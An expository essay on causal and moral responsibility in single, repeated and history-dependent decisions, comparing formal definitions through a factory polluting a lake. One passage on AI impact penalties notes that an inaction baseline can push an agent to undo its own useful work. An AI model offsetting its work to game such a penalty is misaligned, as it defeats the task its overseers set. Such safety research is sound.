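# An agent's responsibility for its effects in single, repeated and history-dependent decisions

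## What it means to be responsible for an effect, and the three decision settings

An agent is causally responsible for an outcome to the extent that its conduct brought the outcome about. Philosophers, lawyers, economists, climate scientists and computer scientists all use this idea, and most test it by comparing what happened with what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. This comparison is easy to state for a single decision. When an agent makes repeated decisions, and especially when each one changes the conditions of the next, people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which comparison to make.

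Suppose a factory discharges waste into a river only once. In a second case, it discharges waste every day into a river whose current carries the waste away overnight, while new fish swim in from upstream. In a third, it discharges waste every day into a lake that keeps most of it. In each case fish die, and the question is whether the factory killed them.

### Causal and moral responsibility

Stecher and Baumgärtner (2024), in *Quantifying agents' causal responsibility in dynamical systems*, treat causal responsibility as purely descriptive. It ascribes consequences to whoever produced them, without praising or blaming them or implying how anyone ought to have acted. People use the word more loosely in everyday speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket that was "responsible" for a car breaking down, where the speaker is only describing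 a cause. Stecher and Baumgärtner would not call the gasket responsible, because they reserve the term for agents who can choose freely among alternatives with foreseeably different consequences.

Being morally responsible for an outcome means being open to praise or blame for it, which requires more than causing it. A young child can cause harm but lack the capacities that make blame appropriate. In a second case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a man flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. His ignorance counts against blaming him, but he caused the explosion just as much as if he had known.

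Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, applies three conditions to such cases. The agent must have chosen autonomously, the choice must be suitably causally connected to the outcome, which he takes to mean that it raised the outcome's probability, and the agent must have believed, or should reasonably have believed, that it would do so. Someone who throws a rock at a tree and breaks a window in a house behind it, having been reasonably unaware of the house, meets the causal condition but not the belief condition. The same is true of a factory whose managers could not have known that a new solvent was poisonous to fish.

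Philosophers dispute whether moral responsibility also requires that the agent could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that it does not. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform an act and is ready to interfere with Jones's deliberation if Jones wavers. Jones performs the act for his own reasons, and Black never steps in. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet he seems responsible for it. Critics reply that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have shown some sign of wavering.

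Formal models still tend to require that the agent could have done otherwise, since without an alternative they have nothing to compare. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) counts an agent as able to do otherwise if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did. In the paper's example, a driver brakes at a yellow light and a lorry runs into him from behind. If the crash happens only when the car brakes and the lorry does not, each driver had an action that would have prevented it, so both are responsible, including the one who was trying to obey the law. This verdict is unobjectionable as a statement about who could have prevented the crash, though it sounds wrong as a judgment of blame.

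### Before and after the outcome

Responsibility also depends on when one asks. *Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, 2023) uses the example of a network of traffic lights in which a separate program controls each junction. Backward-looking responsibility involves tracing a known outcome to particular decisions. If a driver waits too long at one junction, the program there may have made a mistake, or earlier decisions at other junctions may have already made the delay unavoidable. Forward-looking responsibility concerns what an agent can still affect. In the traffic network, it covers the extra waiting time expected over all the ways the traffic might develop.

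An agent's responsibility before an event and its responsibility afterward can differ widely for the same act. A discharge that will probably kill fish may kill none because of a lucky rainstorm. Stecher and Baumgärtner define responsibility before the event as the expected value of responsibility after it, so the two can differ only if the system involves chance. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) similarly distinguishes attribution from anticipation, which concerns the responsibility an agent could incur by making a certain choice.

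Philosophers use similar terms for two ideas other than the ability to affect an outcome that is still open. "Prospective responsibility" often means a duty, such as a parent's duty to care for a child. A "forward-looking account" of moral responsibility justifies blame by the good that blaming does.

### Baseline and intervention

The baseline is the alternative conduct with which one compares what the agent actually did. No claim about an effect can do without one. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, even if the other cause is only the absence of the first. He writes the effect of a treatment *t* on a unit *u*, relative to a control *c*, as

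Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u),

where Y<sub>t</sub>(u) is the response that would follow if the unit received the treatment and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) the response that would follow if it received the control. Nobody can observe both. A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also have spent that year on the old one. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it means that one half of every comparison has to come from an assumption, from averages over other units or from a model.

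For a factory the natural baseline is no discharge, and Stecher and Baumgärtner likewise measure responsibility against not acting. But "not acting" is less definite than it sounds. Researchers who want to penalise artificial agents for unwanted side effects have had to write the baseline into code, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) distinguishes three versions:

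- the starting state, which for the lake is its condition on the day the factory opened;
- inaction throughout, which is the lake today had the factory never discharged anything;
- stepwise inaction, which is the lake today had the factory merely skipped its latest discharge.

Each baseline has a drawback. If a drought has shrunk the lake in the meantime, comparing against the starting state counts the drought as the factory's effect; as *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) points out, this baseline treats all natural change as a side effect. Comparing against inaction throughout excludes the drought, but it may give an agent scored this way a reason to undo its own useful work, to bring the world back to where it would have been. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes this offsetting and explains that stepwise inaction removes the incentive, because the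 comparison branches off from the previous state. But the lake's previous state already contains every earlier discharge, so the comparison misses them all. The same paper warns that doing nothing is not always safe. If the factory also ran the pumps that supply the lake with oxygen, standing idle would kill fish.

Vallentyne distrusts appeals to circumstances that never occurred. He compares the chance of the outcome given the agent's choice with its chance just before she chose, given only that she was about to make some autonomous choice. The earlier chance is still a baseline, which averages over all the choices she might have made.

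An intervention sets an act directly to the alternative, regardless of what would ordinarily have led to it. Suppose that the factory discharges most in hot weather, when demand for its product is high, and that hot weather also starves fish of oxygen. Fish would then die on days of heavy discharge even if the waste were harmless, so a record of discharges and deaths would not be enough to establish that the waste killed them. Setting the discharge to zero while keeping the weather just as hot isolates the contribution of the waste. In a controlled experiment, as Holland describes it, the experimenter decides which units receive the treatment. Outside experiments, factors that no experimenter controls help determine this. Questions about responsibility for past events nearly always concern uncontrolled cases, so the intervention is made in a model of the river rather than in the river itself.

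### What carries over between decisions

The three settings differ in what one decision passes on to the next. The state is whatever a decision passes on that affects later decisions, such as the waste in the lake.

In a one-shot decision, the agent chooses, an outcome follows, and no further choice depends on it. According to *Planning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of a textbook on artificial intelligence, the theory of such decisions assumes that the agent knows which actions are open to it, that a probability distribution over outcomes describes the effect of each action, and that utilities express the agent's preferences. The single discharge fits this description.

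In a stationary repeated decision, the agent faces the same choice each time, and the rule that turns choices into outcomes never changes. "Stationary" can be read in two ways, and the difference matters for responsibility.

On the simpler reading, the rounds are independent. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) call such an environment episodic and give the example of an agent spotting defective parts on an assembly line, where how it handles one part has no bearing on the next. Holland names two assumptions that make the rounds comparable. Temporal stability means that the response to the control does not depend on when the unit receives it, and causal transience means that earlier exposure to the control does not affect the response to the treatment. If both hold, an investigator can get around the fundamental problem by applying the control and then the treatment to the same unit. The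 river that clears overnight is meant to satisfy these conditions, so fresh fish must also arrive each night. Otherwise, yesterday's deaths would leave fewer fish for today, and the fish stock would itself be a state.

On the other reading, the environment responds to the agent by a fixed rule. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies opponents of this type, whose response depends on the agent's last *m* policies. For example, an angling club might restock the river each morning according to how much the factory discharged over the past week. The number of fish it adds can vary even though its rule stays the same. Once the factory has discharged the same amount every day for a week, the restocking stays constant. The days are still not independent rounds, though they may look it, because a change in the discharge would alter the restocking for days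 afterwards.

A history-dependent setting is the general case, in which earlier acts change the options, risks or responses that come later. Wooldridge and colleagues call such environments sequential and give driving a car as an example. The factory on the lake is another, and the angling club is a mild case in which history matters only one week back. A history-dependent setting can still be stationary as *Planning with Uncertainty* uses the term, meaning that the model's transitions and rewards do not depend on the time. The lake is stationary in this sense because the same discharge into the same water has the same effect on any date, even though each discharge adds to what is already in the water.

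Some theorists would deny that the settings differ fundamentally. The essay *Aggregating utility across time* suggests that an agent should treat its future self as it would treat a different agent. Its later choices then become part of its environment, and every decision problem becomes a one-shot problem. This may be sound advice for someone deciding what to do today, but it has an awkward consequence for responsibility. An assessment of each day's discharge would treat the factory's other discharges as background conditions, like the weather, even though the factory made them all.

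### One act or the whole policy

Once the baseline is fixed for the single discharge, "did the factory kill the fish?" can only mean "would these fish have lived if the factory had held its waste back?" In the river that clears overnight, fish die on many days, so the question can be about each day or about the total. Tuesday's waste can kill only Tuesday's fish, so an investigator can assess each day separately and add up the results.

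The act-level and policy-level comparisons can give different answers in the lake example. Suppose that fish die once the waste passes a certain level, and that the lake is now far beyond it. An act-level comparison changes one act and leaves the agent's other acts as they were. Without Tuesday's discharge the lake would still be far too dirty and the fish would still die, so by this comparison Tuesday's discharge did not kill them, and neither did any other single discharge. A policy-level comparison changes the agent's whole policy, meaning the rule that fixes what it does in every situation it may meet, and lets the environment respond to the new rule. If the factory's policy were "never discharge" instead of "discharge every day", the fish would live, so by this comparison the factory killed them. This is a case of overdetermination, in which an outcome has more causes than it needed,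 except that here a single agent supplied all the causes over time. If the lake had only just passed the fatal level, cancelling any one sizeable recent discharge would have saved the fish, and the act-level comparison would have counted each of those discharges as a cause of their deaths.

The act-level comparison can also describe a factory that breaks its own rule, because it changes only one act. If the rule is to discharge whenever the tank is full, cancelling Tuesday's discharge leaves a full tank on Wednesday, but the comparison keeps Wednesday's action as recorded. This may still be the right comparison for some purposes, such as setting a fine for one illegal discharge.

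Research on learning algorithms draws a related distinction between two definitions of regret, the gap between what an agent lost and what it would have lost under the best alternative conduct. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) observes that the standard definition makes little sense when the environment reacts to the agent, because it replaces the agent's entire series of acts but keeps the reactions that the original series provoked. If the anglers restock the river only because the factory is dirty, standard regret would still count those fish when evaluating a clean factory. The paper therefore defines policy regret, in which the environment reacts to the alternative as well. Standard regret is not quite an act-level comparison, since it changes all the acts at once, but it leaves out the environment's response to that change. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*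 (2018) proves that in some environments an agent's average regret per round approaches zero under one definition but not the other, and that this can happen in either direction.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Theory can show what a definition implies and where two definitions give different results. It requires a model because, as Stecher and Baumgärtner note, counterfactual reasoning is possible only in a system whose causal relationships a predictive model can describe. Theory alone cannot show whether the real lake behaves like the model.

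Simulation can show what would have happened without the agent, which nobody can observe directly. *SafeLife 1.0* copies the starting state and runs it forward without the agent. Because chance and chaos make single runs unreliable, it repeats this many times and compares the spread of results with and without the agent. Simulation can also test definitions of cause. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applied a leading formal definition to play of the card game Goofspiel. In one configuration with twelve actions per game, most games contained at least two actions for which the definition violated a condition that the researchers think any good definition should meet. Correcting for such violations shifted the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the method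 of attribution. These figures come from an artificial game, but they show that the choice of definition can matter a good deal in practice.

Experiments with people show how they assign responsibility and which formal definitions come close to their judgements. Triantafyllou planned such a study after finding that existing definitions identified causes that seemed counter-intuitive to him and his colleagues, since other people may not share their intuitions. Participants' beliefs about who is responsible for a polluted lake are relevant to whether a liability rule will seem fair to the people living under it, but they are not evidence of what killed the fish.

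Field attribution deals with real rivers and weather, where nobody can rerun the past. Climate scientists who study a heatwave estimate how much more likely greenhouse gas emissions made it, compared with a modelled climate without them. On Stecher and Baumgärtner's reading, the result measures how necessary climate change was for the event. It also depends on where the investigators draw the line between a heatwave and a warm month, which is largely arbitrary.

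## Theory for a single decision

Two factories, North and South, stand on the same lake. Each decides once whether to discharge its waste, without knowing what the other will do. Both discharge, and the fish die. The lake may be one of two kinds. A two-dose lake can absorb one factory's waste but not both, so the fish die only if both discharge. In a one-dose lake, the fish die if either factory discharges. The deaths in the one-dose lake are overdetermined, because each discharge would have killed the fish without the other.

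An observer would record the same events at both lakes. The definitions below disagree mainly about the one-dose lake, where the fish would have died even without any one factory's dose.

### Causes without degrees

Under the but-for test, the usual legal test of cause, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the act. In the two-dose lake, each discharge counts as a cause of the deaths because the fish would have lived if that factory had not discharged. In the one-dose lake, neither discharge counts as a cause because the other would have killed the fish anyway, even though nothing else killed them.

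The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") avoids this result. Under this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to at least one set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome, but would not be enough without the act. The legal scholar Richard Wright defended the test in papers from 1985 onwards, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares it with the structural definition described below. In the two-dose lake, the set consists of both discharges, and neither is enough alone. In the one-dose lake, each discharge is a sufficient set by itself. Each factory is therefore a cause in both lakes.

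Answering yes for every factory doesn't distinguish the two lakes. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, distinguish them by listing the smallest sets of simultaneous moves that suffice for the outcome. The two-dose lake has one such set, containing both discharges. The one-dose lake has two, each containing one discharge. In their model, overdetermination means having more than one such set.

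They also hold that doing nothing is never an actual cause. A prison guard who loads the gun that another guard fires has causal responsibility for the death. A doctor whose absence lets a patient die has only what they call strategic responsibility, which is based on the choices the doctor had. The distinction is useful, but it can depend on small details. The fish in a lake suffocate whether a factory switches off the oxygen pumps or never switches them on, but only switching them off counts as an action.

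### Degrees of responsibility and blame

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) measures responsibility with a number instead of a yes or no. It starts from a structural model, which is a list of variables with an equation for how each depends on the others. Let N equal 1 if North discharges, S equal 1 if South discharges, and D equal 1 if the fish die, with each equal to 0 otherwise. The equation is D = min(N, S) for the two-dose lake and D = max(N, S) for the one-dose lake.

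An act is a cause, on their definition, if the outcome depends on it either as things stood or after some change to the other variables. The change must not be what alters the outcome: as long as the agent acts as it did, the outcome has to stay the same. If k is the smallest number of changes that makes the outcome depend on the act, the degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

and it is 0 for an act that is not a cause.

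The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. Five of the others would have to switch sides before one vote became decisive, so k = 5 and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every vote for the winner is decisive, so each of those voters has degree 1. In a 1001–0 win, the degree falls to 1/501. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, notes that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

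In the two-dose lake no change is necessary, so each factory has degree 1. In the one-dose lake the other factory would first have to hold back, so k = 1 and each has degree 1/2. These degrees are not shares of a whole, so they need not add up to 1. They do in the one-dose lake, but they add up to 2 in the two-dose lake and to 11/6 in the 11–0 vote. When several agents are responsible for the same outcome, theorists speak of diffusion of responsibility. Diffusion in this formal sense need not make any agent less responsible, since each factory in the two-dose lake still has degree 1.

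An agent's degree of responsibility for the same event also depends on how finely the modeller describes it. Chockler and Halpern borrow a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. In a model with only the two throws and the bottle, both throws are causes, and each child has degree 1/2. If the model also records whose rock hits, Billy's throw is no longer a cause. Suzy's degree then rises to 1, or stays at 1/2 if the modeller rules out situations in which Billy, who is accurate, throws and misses.

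*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a revised definition of cause, under which other variables can be held fixed only at the values they actually had. In the one-dose lake, South's discharge is held in place, so the fish die whatever North does. North's discharge alone is therefore not a cause, but the two discharges together are, and each is part of that cause. This is closer to how people might describe the event, since "the factories killed the fish" sounds more natural than saying that each factory killed them.

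Degrees of responsibility assume that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities. They give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. After the shot, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thought himself as likely as anyone to have the bullet, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

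Now suppose that North thinks South will discharge with probability 0.5. In the one-dose lake, North's discharge will have degree 1/2 if South also discharges and degree 1 if it does not:

0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

In the two-dose lake, North's discharge will have degree of responsibility 1 if South also discharges and 0 if South does not, since the fish then live. The two cases are equally likely, so North's degree of blame is 0.5. Once the fish are dead, a factory on the two-dose lake has twice the degree of responsibility of one on the one-dose lake, but beforehand it has the lower degree of blame, because its discharge has an even chance of doing no harm. If the other factory discharges with probability p, the degree of blame is p in the two-dose lake and 1 − p/2 in the one-dose lake. The two are equal when p is 2/3.

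The degree of blame depends heavily on which probabilities are used to calculate it. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects has degree of blame 0 for a death those side effects cause. A lawyer will argue that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is much higher if it is calculated from the beliefs the doctor would then have had. Chockler and Halpern point out that different legal theories have used the agent's actual beliefs before the act, the beliefs the agent should have had, and the beliefs the agent has afterwards.

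### Raising the probability, and the cost of restraint

Another family of measures compares probabilities directly instead of counting changes. Vallentyne motivates it with an example of two tyres, one in excellent condition and one close to failing. Puncturing either tyre guarantees a flat, but he holds that the person who punctures the better tyre is more responsible because they raised the probability of a flat by more.

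The simplest measure compares the probability that the fish die if North discharges with the probability if it holds back. South again discharges with probability 0.5. In the one-dose lake, the fish die for certain if North discharges and with probability 0.5 if it does not. In the two-dose lake, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0. When South's odds are even, therefore, the measure is the same for both lakes, because discharging raises the probability of death by 0.5 in each.

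Vallentyne's own figure is usually lower, because his baseline, the chance just before the choice, already includes how likely the agent was to make that choice. If North was 50 per cent likely to discharge, the fish in the one-dose lake already faced a 0.75 chance of death, and North's choice raised it by only 0.25. North's responsibility for a given discharge falls as its prior chance of discharging rises, from 0.5 if it had been certain to hold back to 0.05 if it was 90 per cent likely to discharge.

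He accepts this. He argues that an agent's tendencies are partly a matter of luck, and that a baseline of no choice would treat someone with a congenital inability to defer gratification the same as someone without it. A predictable agent may also bear responsibility for many earlier choices, which can add up. This defence is reasonable for people, whose tendencies may be inborn, but much less convincing for a factory whose tendency to discharge comes from its business plan.

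Vallentyne's measure works well for overdetermination as long as neither act was likely. If two people shoot a victim simultaneously, and each had only a 1 per cent chance of shooting, each raises the probability of death from about 2 per cent to 100 per cent. Each is therefore almost fully responsible. Vallentyne denies that this is double counting, because the two figures are not meant to be added.

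Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare each act with the alternatives to it, and they add a factor for cost. For an act *a*, an alternative *a′* and a bad outcome, let δ be the amount by which *a* makes the outcome more probable than *a′* does, or 0 if it does not. The degree of blameworthiness of *a* relative to *a′* is

δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N,

where c is the expected cost of an act to the agent and N is a number larger than any of these costs. (This N has nothing to do with the factory North.) The overall degree is the highest value over all alternatives. They introduce cost because of cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, yet few people would blame him.

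For North, δ is 0.5 in either lake. If holding the waste back costs 40 units more than discharging it and N is 100, North's blameworthiness is 0.5 × 60/100 = 0.3. If N is 400, it is 0.45. A larger N gives less weight to cost, and the formula does not determine how large N should be. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective".

Blameworthiness in this sense does not require intention, which has a separate definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act not affected that outcome. A factory that wants only to empty its tank would discharge the waste even if the waste were harmless to fish, so it does not intend to kill them, though it may still be to blame for their deaths.

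The theory uses a different baseline for praise, comparing a praiseworthy act only with the default, which is usually doing nothing. If it compared the act with every alternative, Bob would get full credit for Tom's survival because he could have shot Tom and did not. Likewise, a factory earns no praise for leaving the lake unpoisoned when nobody expected it to poison the lake.

### Whether the agent could have avoided the outcome

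In 2012, Braham and van Hees combined cause and alternative in a definition of moral responsibility with three conditions. According to McHugh's lecture slides *Moral Responsibility* (2020), the agent must have acted as a free and conscious agent, must have causally contributed to the outcome, and must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. The alternative need only have lowered the agent's chance of contributing to the outcome, not prevented the outcome.

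If we use the NESS test to decide who contributed, both factories meet all three conditions in both lakes. North could not have saved the fish in the one-dose lake, but it could have avoided contributing to their deaths by holding back its waste. Braham and van Hees say the same of two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment.

McHugh offers counterexamples in both directions. A senior and a junior officer both order a charge that turns out to be a war crime, and the soldiers obey whoever is more senior. The junior officer's order caused nothing, so the definition does not hold him responsible, yet he seems to share responsibility. In another case, two committee members vote down a proposal whose failure bankrupts their company, but the secretary reads only one of the votes. The member whose vote was not read seems no less responsible than the other. One repair is to require only that,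 for all the agent knew, it was contributing to the outcome. Another is to hold such people responsible for the attempt. McHugh objects that a person who tries to get onto the committee in order to vote no, and fails, has also attempted to cause the outcome but does not seem responsible for it.

Conversely, a family that takes a long-comatose patient off life support meets all three conditions for responsibility for the death, yet many people would not blame them. The definition therefore captures who is responsible for an outcome better than who deserves blame for it.

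Many formal models, including the one in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026), require more than an opportunity to avoid contributing. The agent must have been able to prevent the harm whatever the others did, as in the case of the braking driver. By this strategic test, each factory is responsible in the two-dose lake, because holding back would have guaranteed that the fish lived. In the one-dose lake neither factory could guarantee this, so no individual is responsible for the deaths, which is called a responsibility gap. The gap remains even if North alone discharges. North is then a but-for cause with degree of responsibility 1, but it could not have guaranteed that the fish lived, because South might have discharged too. The strategic test cannot be the whole account of responsibility, because here it finds the only polluter not responsible.

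Mohsen and Naumov show how widespread such gaps can be. In their example, three factories must each dump a load of waste into a lake, and two loads in the same lake kill its fish. Factory 1 can use Lake A or B, factory 2 can use B or C, and factory 3 can use A or C. Harm means dead fish in any of the lakes. If the factories choose simultaneously, none of them can guarantee that all the fish survive, so there is a gap whenever fish die. If they choose in turn, the set of outcomes that fall into the gap changes. The gap also depends on how the harm is defined. If only dead fish in Lake B counted, factory 1 could always have prevented the harm by dumping into Lake A.

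In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) instead hold the others' conduct fixed. They call an agent passively responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented the outcome given what the others actually did. Suppose that factories 1 and 2 both dumped into Lake B while factory 3 used Lake A. Factory 2 is passively responsible because it could have saved all the fish by using Lake C. Factory 1 is not, because its only other choice was Lake A, where its load would have joined factory 3's.

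This seems harsh on factory 2, which did not know what factory 3 would do. Parker and colleagues therefore define a stricter notion, liability, which allows for excuses. An agent is liable only if the alternative that would have prevented the outcome would also have been at least as good whatever the others had done. Factory 2 is not liable, because using Lake C would have killed the fish there if factory 3 had chosen it too. North has no such excuse if it is the only factory to discharge into the one-dose lake and the fish are all that matter, since not discharging could never have been worse for them. If the model ranks production above fish, however, North has an excuse again, so the definition protects the fish only if whoever writes the ranking places them high enough.

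*Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina et al., 2026) summarises the standard strategic definition for groups. A group is responsible for an outcome if the outcome occurred, the group had a strategy to prevent it, and no smaller part of the group had one. In the one-dose lake, the two factories together meet these conditions, so the gap concerns only individuals. The definition makes the factories jointly responsible for killing the fish, but does not determine how to divide the bill between them. When agents have incomplete knowledge, the paper also requires them to know which strategy would have worked. For example, every safe has a combination that opens it, but someone who does not know the combination could not, in the relevant sense, have opened the safe.

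Their main amendment is to drop the condition that the harm occurred. A medical adviser must choose among treatments for a patient who has a 60 per cent chance of dying untreated. Treatment A lowers this to 55 per cent, B to 30 and C to 10. Since no treatment guarantees survival, the standard definition never makes the adviser responsible, even for choosing A. Gladyshev and colleagues consider three alternatives:

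- an agent is responsible if it took the risk above a set threshold when it could have kept it below;
- an agent is responsible if it did not choose the lowest risk available, which covers an adviser who chooses A or B;
- an agent is responsible if it increased the existing risk when it could have avoided doing so, which covers none of the three treatments.

The lowest-risk rule is too strict for a self-driving car that has a 0.001 per cent risk of an accident on a motorway, because it would make the car responsible for not pulling over and stopping. The rule against increasing risk applies only if the car speeds up and raises the risk to 0.005 per cent. Gladyshev and colleagues do not choose between the three rules, and they consider their main contribution to be the logic that can express them all.

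Either of the last two rules would close the gap in the one-dose lake if the model treated South's discharge as a matter of chance, because North could have left the risk at 0.5 but raised it to 1. If the model treats South as an agent free to do anything, the gap remains, because North cannot guarantee a lower risk by holding back. North's responsibility can therefore depend on whether the modeller treats South as an agent or as a source of chance.

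The table compares the results when both factories discharge. Where a measure uses probabilities, the other factory discharges with probability 0.5.

| Definition, applied to each factory | Two-dose lake | One-dose lake |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | yes | no |
| NESS cause | yes | yes |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 |
| Degree of blame | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rise in probability over holding back | 0.5 | 0.5 |
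| Rise over the chance before choosing, if the factory was itself undecided | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Agency, contribution and opportunity to avoid contributing | responsible | responsible |
| Strategic test | responsible | not responsible |

### If the other factory was going to discharge anyway

Several of these figures depend on what North expects of South. In the one-dose lake, North's blameworthiness before any allowance for cost is 1 − p, so it falls to 0 if North is certain that South will discharge. The same applies to South, so if each factory is certain that the other will discharge and both do, the fish die and neither factory is to blame.

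Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner raise this problem themselves, using the example of a group of fishermen whose fish stock will collapse if more than a few of them overfish. They all overfish, but each bears little blame because each justifiably expected the others to do so. With n fishermen, each might bear much less than an equal 1/n share of the blame, a result Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find "somewhat disconcerting".

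There is a good case for letting such beliefs count. If North knows that the fish are doomed, holding back its waste would cost it money and save nothing, and it is odd to blame someone for declining a useless sacrifice. The objection is that every factory can use this excuse. Each relies on the other's misconduct, and the excuse gets stronger as more of them misbehave. Requiring the beliefs to be reasonable does not help. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take a drunk driver who thought himself safe and replace his estimate with a more sensible one, but North's belief about South is already reasonable and true.

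They suggest treating the group as a single agent, but leave the details to further research. The fishermen together could have saved the stock, so the group's blameworthiness is close to 1. Chockler and Halpern's measures might then help to divide it among the members.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is less sensitive to this excuse, because it counts contributions to an overdetermined outcome. As North becomes certain that South will discharge, North's degree of blame in the one-dose lake falls only to 1/2. With more agents, the degree of blame exceeds the increase in the probability of death by a larger factor. If ten factories share a one-dose lake and each expects every other to discharge with probability 0.5, independently, one factory's discharge raises the probability of death by about 0.002, the chance that none of the other nine discharges, while its degree of blame is about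 0.2.

Braham and van Hees would not excuse North, since it could have avoided contributing. Their answer to "if I don't do it, someone else will" is to let someone else do it and be responsible instead. McHugh uses the example of Norway's oil industry to point out a weakness in this answer, which is that an agent may be able to do less harm than whoever would replace it. If a dirtier plant would take over North's site, North could avoid responsibility by closing down, but the lake would end up more polluted.

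The probability measures therefore help in deciding what North should do, because they estimate what its restraint would achieve. They are poorly suited to deciding who is responsible for the dead fish, because every factory's figure can be zero even when the factories killed the fish. Deciding that requires a test of contribution, such as NESS.

### Frankfurt's objection

Mohsen and Naumov's definition requires that the agent could have done otherwise, but they acknowledge that Frankfurt constructed cases in which this requirement fails. In one, Black stands ready to interfere with Jones but never needs to. This case affects some of the definitions above much more than others.

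In a milder version, North is the only factory on a one-dose lake, and a saboteur is ready to open its valve if the manager leaves it shut. The manager opens the valve for her own reasons, and the saboteur does nothing. She seems as responsible as any other polluter. But the fish would have died anyway, so her act fails the but-for test, she had no strategy that guaranteed their survival, and she did not make their death more probable.

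Definitions based on contribution give the more plausible answer. Her opening the valve was sufficient by itself to kill the fish, so it passes the NESS test. Chockler and Halpern's definition allows the saboteur's inaction to be held fixed, in which case the fish live if she leaves the valve shut. Since no variable besides her action is changed from its actual value, k is 0 and her degree of responsibility is 1. She also meets Braham and van Hees's third condition, because she could have left the saboteur to kill the fish.

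Frankfurt's own case is harder, because Black would have made Jones perform the act himself. So Jones could not have avoided contributing either, unless showing a sign of wavering counts as an alternative. A formal model cannot settle whether he had an alternative, because the modeller must first decide how many actions Jones has. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explicitly set aside the problem of free will and assume that agents always have choices.

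Vallentyne rejects Frankfurt's conclusion, arguing that an act can be trivially sufficient for an outcome. If it is bound to rain in a minute, opening an umbrella now is sufficient, given the circumstances, for rain, yet nobody is responsible for the rain. But this is an objection only to definitions that require nothing beyond sufficiency. Opening the umbrella fails the NESS test, because any set of conditions sufficient for rain remains sufficient without it. One can therefore hold the manager responsible for the fish without holding anyone responsible for the rain.

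### What the one-shot model holds fixed

All the calculations for North change only its act. The possible acts, the initial condition of the lake and the rule that determines deaths from discharges stay the same. South's act either stays the same or follows a probability that does not depend on North's choice. No later decision depends on the outcome.

An investigator can separate North's part from everything else because South cannot see North's choice and respond to it. Changing North's act can therefore change other things only through the lake. The investigator needs to know how the lake works and what South did or was likely to do, but not how South would have reacted.

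However, the but-for effects of separate discharges need not add up to the total harm. If 100 fish die in the two-dose lake, holding back either discharge would have saved all 100, so the two but-for effects total 200. In the one-dose lake they total 0. They would add up to the number of dead fish only if the discharges acted independently, for example by poisoning separate bays.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner remark that the agent's action could be a whole strategy carried out over time without affecting their framework. This is formally correct, since a variable can stand for a year's discharges as easily as for one. But the framework then compares entire policies and no longer assigns a separate effect to any single discharge.

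## Theory for repeated decisions in a stationary environment

In the river that clears overnight, nothing carries over from one day to the next, so each discharge can have its own separate effect. Suppose the chance of a fish kill is 1 per cent on a day without a discharge, because of heat or disease, and 2 per cent on a day with one. The factory then faces the same one-shot decision every morning.

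### What adds up over a hundred days

Over 100 days without any discharge, the expected number of fish kills is 1. With a discharge every day, it is 2. Daily discharges therefore add one expected kill, and each discharge adds 0.01, whatever the factory does on the other days.

The chance of at least one fish kill, by contrast, rises from 63.4 per cent (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) without the discharges to 86.7 per cent (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>) with them. Doubling the daily risk adds only 23.3 percentage points because heat or disease would often have killed fish on some day anyway.

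This matters if the harm depends on the whole period, for example if the river loses its conservation status after the first kill. The effect of a single discharge then depends on how many others there are. Cancelling one discharge out of 100 lowers the chance of losing the status by 0.14 points, whereas adding one to an otherwise clean period raises it by 0.37 points. Multiplying these effects by 100 gives about 13.5 and 37 points, neither of which equals the 23.3 points that the factory's whole conduct adds. This definition of the harm connects the days even though nothing carries over in the water from one day to the next.

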